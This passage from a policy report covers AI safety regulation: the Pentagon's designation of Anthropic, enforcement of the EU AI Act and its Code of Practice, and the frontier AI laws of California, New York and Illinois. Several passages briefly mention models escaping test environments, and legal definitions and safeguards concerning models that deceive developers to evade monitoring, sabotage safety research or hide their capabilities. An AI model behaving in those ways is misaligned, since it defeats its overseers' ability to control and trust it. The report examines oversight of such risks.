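The executive can also penalise a company for limits it places on its own models. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. That label is meant mainly for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage or spy on military systems, and it can exclude a company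 from defence work. Lawfare called its use against Anthropic "legally dubious".

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws.

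The appeals court's reasoning matters for safety practice because many safeguards depend on the same control over a model after release. A developer that can update a model, block a type of request or cut off a user can correct mistakes that its tests missed. But a supplier with that control could also change or disable a military customer's system during an operation. The government has a real interest in avoiding that, but it could protect itself by buying from another company, without labelling Anthropic a risk.

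Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November. Even if Anthropic eventually wins, other developers have seen what can happen to a developer that insists on a restriction. In the same year, the government punished Anthropic for restricting the military's use of its models and took two of its models off the market because it considered their safeguards too weak. Neither action needed a new law, and Order 14409 gives developers little help in predicting the next one.

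## The European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act remains in force when a government changes, unlike an executive order. Developers of general-purpose models have had to follow its rules for such models since 2 August 2025, but at first no authority could punish a breach. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to investigate and fine developers through its AI Office.

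### What the Act requires, and of which models

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform many different tasks. The duties that apply to every developer of such a model have little to do with severe risk. Developers must document the model, give information to authorities and to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

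The safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. Engineers often estimate training computation with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold of 10^25. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. The developer can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold that it considers equally dangerous.

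The developer of a model with systemic risk has four further duties:

- to evaluate the model by recognised methods, which include attacking it to find weaknesses;
- to assess systemic risks and reduce them;
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- to protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders.

The Act does not define how much testing is enough or how much risk is too much.

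The law firm WSGR noted that models on the European market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, so two competing models had legal deadlines two years apart.

### How a voluntary code works inside a binding law

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, with comments from more than 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

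A developer that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, and the AI Office then mainly checks whether it has done so. If a developer that had not signed relied entirely on its own staff to test whether a model could help with biological weapons, for example, it would have to persuade the AI Office that this was adequate, whereas a signatory could point to the outside evaluation that the Code describes.

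Signing the Code also affects how the regulator treats a company. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that, in its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and warns other companies to expect more numerous and detailed requests for information. Signing does not give a company immunity, however. The Act reserves a formal presumption of compliance for companies that follow official European technical standards.

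### The safety and security chapter

For a new model, the chapter works roughly as follows:

1. The developer writes a safety framework that sets out how it will assess risks, which levels of risk it will accept, what safeguards it will use and who is responsible. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it.
2. It identifies the model's risks. Every signatory must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
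3. It tests the model for those risks, and normally has outside evaluators test it too.
4. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards, or hold back or withdraw the model.
5. It sends the AI Office a model report that explains the tests, the safeguards and why it considers the risk acceptable.
6. It monitors the model after release and updates the report, at least every six months for its most capable models.

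The model report resembles a system card, but it goes to the AI Office, a regulator that can ask for more. The developer does not need the office's permission to release the model. It has to deliver the report only by the day of release, and can send the full version up to 15 business days later if it has provided an interim report and the office accepts that it is acting in good faith. A dangerous model could therefore be on sale before any official had read the developer's case for releasing it.

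The rule on outside evaluation has two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could become a large loophole if nobody defines "qualified". The AI Office has started to define the term. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should know the field they are testing, such as biology, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

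The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for independent auditors but sets no such criteria. The European criteria are provisional, and participants asked for changes to how the Office would score financial independence. Financial independence is the hardest part to settle because developers usually pay their own evaluators.

The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines, which run from the time the developer learns of its model's involvement:

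| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Neither the Hiroshima code nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for incident reports.

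### Who signed, and why Meta refused

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

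Meta did not sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also cited a letter in which more than 40 European companies had asked the Commission to pause the Act. Mistral signed the Code even though its chief executive had signed that letter. Google also signed, but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

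Kaplan's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis. The Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", which leaves developers a choice, whereas the Code makes external testing the norm. His complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker, because the Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the Code, and the Act's broad wording leaves more uncertainty than the Code's detailed steps. By refusing to sign, Meta kept more freedom to choose its methods but gave up the easiest way to prove that they are adequate.

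### Twelve months of duties without penalties

Until August 2026 the AI Office could not compel developers to answer its questions. It held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and developers discussed how the developers assessed and reduced risks. The European Commission said the dialogues were meant to help developers "improve their practices", and that most of the relevant developers had signed the Code and were implementing it. Mätzler called the supervision "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers under the Act, so he saw the supervision from the companies' side.

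Neither account mentions a developer adding a test or delaying a release because of a dialogue. The Commission also has an interest in presenting its first year as productive. The dialogues may well have changed practice, since engineers can be franker with a regulator that is not about to fine them, but the only public evidence of this comes from the Commission itself.

The summaries of training content are easier to check because developers have to publish them. Many developers had supplied only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. So a binding duty without a penalty did not get every company to publish even a short document. Developers may not have treated the safety duties the same way, because describing training data may help copyright owners to sue, which gives companies a particular reason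 to say little about it.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Act gives the Commission four main powers over developers of general-purpose models.

| Power | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand documents, such as model reports and test results |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Test it or appoint experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code |
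| Require measures (Article 93) | Make the developer comply or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU |
| Impose fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Christoph described three of the Commission's powers as a sequence in which it requests information, evaluates the model and then requires measures. The Commission can evaluate a model when the developer's information is insufficient, or when the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, warns of a systemic risk. It can require measures if it finds a breach or a serious risk. It can also impose fines at every stage. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a developer can be fined for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model, even if the model itself is safe.

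The Commission can also settle a case without finding a breach. Suppose it suspects that a developer's filters against cyberattacks are too weak. The developer could offer to have outsiders test the filters before every major release, and the Commission could make that offer legally binding, so the developer could no longer drop the testing whenever it chose. European competition authorities have long settled cases this way.

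These powers took effect on schedule even though the EU amended the Act in 2026. The amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. WSGR noted that the amendment did not change the duties for general-purpose models or the date of their enforcement.

### Requests, but no fines, by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with the copyright rules, according to Euractiv. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety:

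- how they protected their models from theft, by people or by AI;
- how much access they gave outside evaluators;
- what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitored the use of a model after release.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the security questions also covered whether models ran in environments they could not escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

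The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests had not gone to every developer, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some of them. The choice of recipients may therefore partly reflect which companies had been talking to the Commission, so receiving a request does not show that a company's practices were among the worst. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

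The Commission later sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments, although lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to models still being tested. By 6 December it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission had not announced a fine or restricted any model under these rules.

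By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. Nothing indicates that the Commission used its formal power of evaluation to obtain access, so the developers may have granted it voluntarily, as they do for CAISI in the United States. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

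Four months without a fine is normal for the Commission. Christoph compared the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a formal case against X within months of that law's duties taking effect in August 2023 and soon opened others, but none led to a fine in the first year. He argued that platforms took the duties more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. The AI Act may work the same way, but developers replace their leading models every few months, so a two-year case would end with a decision about a model that few people still used.

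### Whether developers changed what they do

Much of the Code describes things that leading developers were already doing. In early 2025, Lily Stelling and other researchers compared the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the draft's safety measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. A relevant passage can be much weaker than the measure it resembles, and some companies may not do what they publish. Even so, the Code could change relatively little at a company like Anthropic, whose framework was nearly two years old when the Code appeared. It could change more at companies that were further behind.

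xAI is one of those companies. It released the final version of its framework in August 2025, the month in which the Act's duties began. The timing fits an effect of the Code, but xAI may only have been keeping its overdue promise from Seoul.

Harmful manipulation is a better test, because few developers treated it as a severe risk and the Code requires every signatory to assess it. In September 2025, two months after the final Code appeared, Google DeepMind added a danger threshold for manipulation to its framework. It had studied manipulation for years and might have added the threshold anyway, but the Code is a likely reason for the timing, since the threshold matches one of the four risks the Code lists. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework in April 2025, but it signed the Code a few months later and so agreed to assess that risk for the AI Office.

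The most certain change is in what developers must tell a public authority. Before the Act, no law required them to give a regulator a risk assessment of each major model or to report serious incidents involving those models. The Commission confirmed on 7 September 2026 that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but according to Cornelißen, the Commission's spokesman would not say when it arrived. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company reported in time.

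Comparing signatories with Meta, which did not sign, does little to isolate the Code's effect. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Meta's safety framework earned a better grade than those of xAI and Mistral, so signing did not guarantee a good public framework. But the Code only requires developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is necessary to deal with systemic risks. Mistral could have given the AI Office a much better document than the public has seen. Meta also has the same legal duties as the signatories, so the comparison could show at most what signing adds to the Act.

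### Staff, secrecy and pressure

The AI Office has few people for this work. It had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, a Commission official told Soares. CSIS had counted about 18 models above the EU threshold in May, so the safety team had roughly two people per model. That team also has to develop evaluation methods, read incident reports and follow new research. The Commission has asked for 38 more people, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank that wants stronger oversight of AI, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph.

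Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate its staff on the few developers of the most capable models. That would suit its safety duties, since those models probably pose most of the danger. But the copyright requests went to more than 30 companies, and staff have to read the answers. Outside experts can supply some of the missing knowledge. The Scientific Panel has already contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, including what the two companies had changed in their safety practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. However, its members only advise and cannot replace a permanent team of testers.

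A small staff also makes it hard to check what developers report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The groups objected that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and called for the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. For example, a developer that underestimates its training computation could report a figure below the 10^25 threshold and avoid the safety duties. The AI Office needs an independent way to estimate that figure to know which companies to question.

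Employees can tell the AI Office things that a model report may omit. The Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. Confidentiality protects the people who use these channels, and keeping some model reports secret is also reasonable, because a full account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers. But researchers cannot compare secret reports from one year to the next. They could begin to measure the Act's effect, without learning dangerous details, if the Commission published how many models each developer had reported on, how often outsiders had tested those models and how often the Commission had asked for changes.

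Political pressure could matter more than any of this, because the Commission decides how hard to enforce. Soares reported that when the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A large fine against OpenAI or Anthropic could bring a similar response. Some of the pressure comes from within Europe, where fears about competitiveness have slowed the Act's implementation, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, complained instead that enforcement was too weak.

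Developers have some bargaining power because they can launch late in Europe or not at all. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of the unpredictable regulatory environment. The episode shows that a large developer will forgo European users for a while when it dislikes a rule. It is poor evidence about the AI Act's safety duties, however, because Meta's main dispute at the time was over the use of Europeans' personal data for training.

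Delaying a model's launch in Europe protects Europeans from its direct misuse there, but someone elsewhere can still use the model to attack a European hospital. The Act improves safety practice more widely when a developer wants to sell the same model everywhere, because any test or safeguard the developer adds to comply with the Act then usually also covers customers in other countries.

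## State frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the first American statute written for frontier developers, requires the largest ones to write and follow their own safety rules, whereas the EU's Code of Practice lists risks that every signatory must assess. New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to SB 53, but in 2026 only California's was in force.

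### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of California's members of Congress had taken the unusual step of intervening over SB 1047. Newsom asked for rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, then convened the working group that produced the report by Bommasani and colleagues. The comparison below draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

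| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duties before training | Safety protocols, cybersecurity and a way to shut the model down completely | None |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

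For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the definitions that decide which companies the law covers. The final version only lets the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature.

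### What SB 53 requires, and of whom

The law sets duties for two groups of developers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, focuses on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

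A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluation, the security of model weights and risks from internal use. The law does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. It also does not require an outside evaluation, only a description of how the company approaches one. The company must review the framework every year. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making a material change, but it does not need anyone's approval.

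Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the day of its release. The report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

A large developer must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office that it will follow another reasonable schedule, and the office keeps them confidential. The Cal OES portal, described in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, also takes reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public.

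A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- access to, tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
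- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first of these definitions, but would have five days to report it under the EU's Code of Practice. The narrow definitions also explain why California said that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below its reporting threshold.

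The whistleblower rules forbid a developer from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

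SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and sees a colleague falsify a test result would probably not be covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the narrow eligibility to late amendments. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a breach of SB 53, though that law helps less when a practice is dangerous but legal.

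Under California's SB 53, only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for the fine. A smaller company with a model above the threshold must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

### What developers changed around January 2026

The leading companies already had safety frameworks before SB 53. According to the law's findings, major developers had made these frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported enough. The Future of Life Institute found that five American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as the Californian and European deadlines approached.

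Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, about two weeks before the law took effect. The company wrote that much of the framework reflected practices it had followed for years, and that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy. The claim about earlier practices is credible because Anthropic had published the Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023.

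OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, five months after the law took effect. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, it would place the model in one of three tiers, each with different safeguards (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI told Fortune that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices matched "specific regulatory requirements".

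OpenAI's new framework cannot be attributed to California's SB 53 alone. It covers the same four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess. One of them is manipulation, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in 2025, so the EU code is a likelier reason than SB 53 for the company to have brought it back.

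Public evidence is too limited to show whether companies across the industry began publishing model reports more regularly. Before the law, companies sometimes skipped them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, and xAI released Grok 4 without one that July. In 2026 OpenAI published system cards with GPT-5.3-Codex, the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. This is consistent with compliance, but OpenAI had already published system cards for most of its important models, so it doesn't show whether the law changed the company's practice. Better evidence would come from a company that used to skip them.

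The confidential duties may have changed safety practice more. Before 2026, no American law required developers to send a public authority regular summaries of internal-use risk. Outsiders cannot see whether the summaries have led a company to monitor its models better. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, with the companies' names removed, but the law doesn't require it to publish anything about the summaries.

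### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of a breach came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category of the company's Preparedness Framework. A model in that category could cause significant harm through hacking, especially if automated or used at scale.

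OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards to prevent models with high cyber risk from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had checked the Seoul commitments, complained that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. Because SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, doing so would also break the law.

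*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had stated that the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability, so on its reading the framework did not require the extra safeguards.

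OpenAI based that belief on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous.

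The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, as is normal for a prosecutor. Developers have therefore learned nothing from the case about how California will interpret their frameworks.

### Enforcing rules that the company wrote

To win a case over GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general would have to show that the Midas Project's reading of the framework was right, or that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote the framework, chose the tests and employed the experts who interpreted the results. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but they are usually reluctant to fine a company for conduct that a rule did not clearly forbid.

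SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, but it makes no such exception for breaking the framework itself. If OpenAI sincerely believed its own reading of the framework, the law might therefore excuse what it said about GPT-5.3-Codex, but not its decision to release the model without the safeguards.

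The larger problem is that a law encourages vague frameworks if it fines companies for breaking promises but barely regulates what they must promise. Companies have a reason to avoid precise promises in their next frameworks, because the attorney general can enforce them. Stelling and colleagues had already found this kind of vague drafting.

Developers can also divide their commitments between two documents. OpenAI and Anthropic now each have an older framework and a newer one written for regulators. If only the newer one counts as the framework required by law, a company can keep its strictest commitments in the older one and drop them without risking a fine. No court has decided whether SB 53 allows this.

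The Midas Project's September 2026 complaint illustrates how OpenAI's two frameworks differ. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, but its system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra assigned none of the risk tiers promised in its Frontier Governance Framework. The Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, so according to the Midas Project, OpenAI had published no assessment of that risk. By then the watchdog had alleged at least three violations that year. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied.

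This complaint should be easier to judge than the first, because anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier. OpenAI appears either to have broken its framework by never assigning the tiers, or to have assigned them privately and left them out of a report that must summarise the results of such assessments. OpenAI would need to argue that its Preparedness results were enough, or that it had a legal reason to withhold the rest.

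Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 sets a low bar, since a company need only choose its own plan, communicate honestly about it and follow it. Even so, the law made accusations more consequential. Companies that the Midas Project criticised over the Seoul commitments risked only embarrassment, whereas in 2026 OpenAI had to answer a charge that could lead to a fine. John Bailey, in a report for AEI, defended letting companies choose their own plans because AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules to keep up. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute does not refute that view, because a legislator in 2025 might well have chosen the wrong safeguard for a coding model in 2026, but flexible rules still need someone other than the company to interpret them.

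### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It would have applied to companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing power, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

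Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amended law follows California's definitions and drops the ban on risky releases. Companies must still report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, a shorter deadline than California's. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

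Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill drew nearly unanimous support from both parties. Its main addition to the California and New York laws is the annual outside audit that SB 1047 would have required. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found that the three states' laws have nearly identical definitions, duties and enforcement mechanisms, and that advocates had tried and failed to get an audit requirement into the other two.

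| Law | Signed | In force | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | January 2026 | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start in January 2028 | Required every year |

The Illinois law's requirements take effect on staggered dates, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The delay matters little for frameworks, since California already requires them from the same companies. But no developer has to undergo an Illinois audit before 2028.

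The Illinois auditor checks whether a company complies with its own framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explained. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could look for records of how OpenAI understood its rule before the release. If engineers had expected to add the safeguards and managers then reinterpreted the wording, the records might show it. An audit would be less useful if the framework had never promised the safeguards.

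The Illinois law also makes it harder to attribute new audits to the White House accord of September 2026. When the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, those the Illinois law covers already knew that its audit requirement would begin in January 2028, so they may be preparing for it early.

The three laws could affect how developers behave well outside the three states. Lawmakers estimated that these states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Training a separate model for each state would make little commercial sense, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expected many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. OpenAI has endorsed this arrangement, which it calls "reverse federalism". In August 2026, after its models had escaped from a test environment, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a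 law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company under public pressure has an obvious reason to make such a request, but the request still weakens the argument that a tougher law would be unworkable.

### Who verifies, and what California still has to decide

Supporters of SB 53 describe it as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by letting companies, which hold most of the technical knowledge, design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims.

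SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on checking what they do. It tells the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports and lets the attorney general sue, but it gives neither the power to test a model, which the European Commission has under the AI Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year is consistent with that objection, since both public complaints about OpenAI came from a small non-profit reading published documents. Reading those documents can reveal a missing risk tier but not whether a company ran a test properly.

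The Carnegie report also wants California to build up the pool of people able to evaluate models and to make sure that it hears about enough serious incidents. It identified several choices that the state still has to make:

- Which companies should the law cover? A computing threshold is simple, but a developer can make a dangerous model with less computing power as methods improve. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 2027, and has to consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered.
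- How detailed should a framework be? More detail makes promises easier to enforce, but may tie a company to a test that is soon out of date. The attorney general could clarify this by bringing a case.
- How should officials sort incident reports? If they treat every report as urgent, they may miss the one that matters. If they set the bar too high, they will learn about new dangers from the news.

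One contributor to the report now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and an adviser at OpenAI. These jobs give them useful knowledge, though developers have an interest in keeping the system flexible.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Federal preemption could override these state laws before anyone can measure their effects. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill. Republicans revived the idea that autumn and considered attaching it to the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They later pulled back, according to DC Journal.

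President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome. Under the order, states with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so developers must comply with a state law unless the task force persuades a judge that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

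The order did not stop the states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. The Illinois law's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the president's threat. In August 2026 KPMG still described challenges to state AI laws as a possibility. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own, but KPMG thought it unclear whether such options would protect the laws from a challenge.

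In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate draft of September 2026 would also override state laws, but it would let the federal government block unsafe models, a power no state has. Preemption could therefore leave developers with stricter duties or with almost none, depending on what replaces the state laws.

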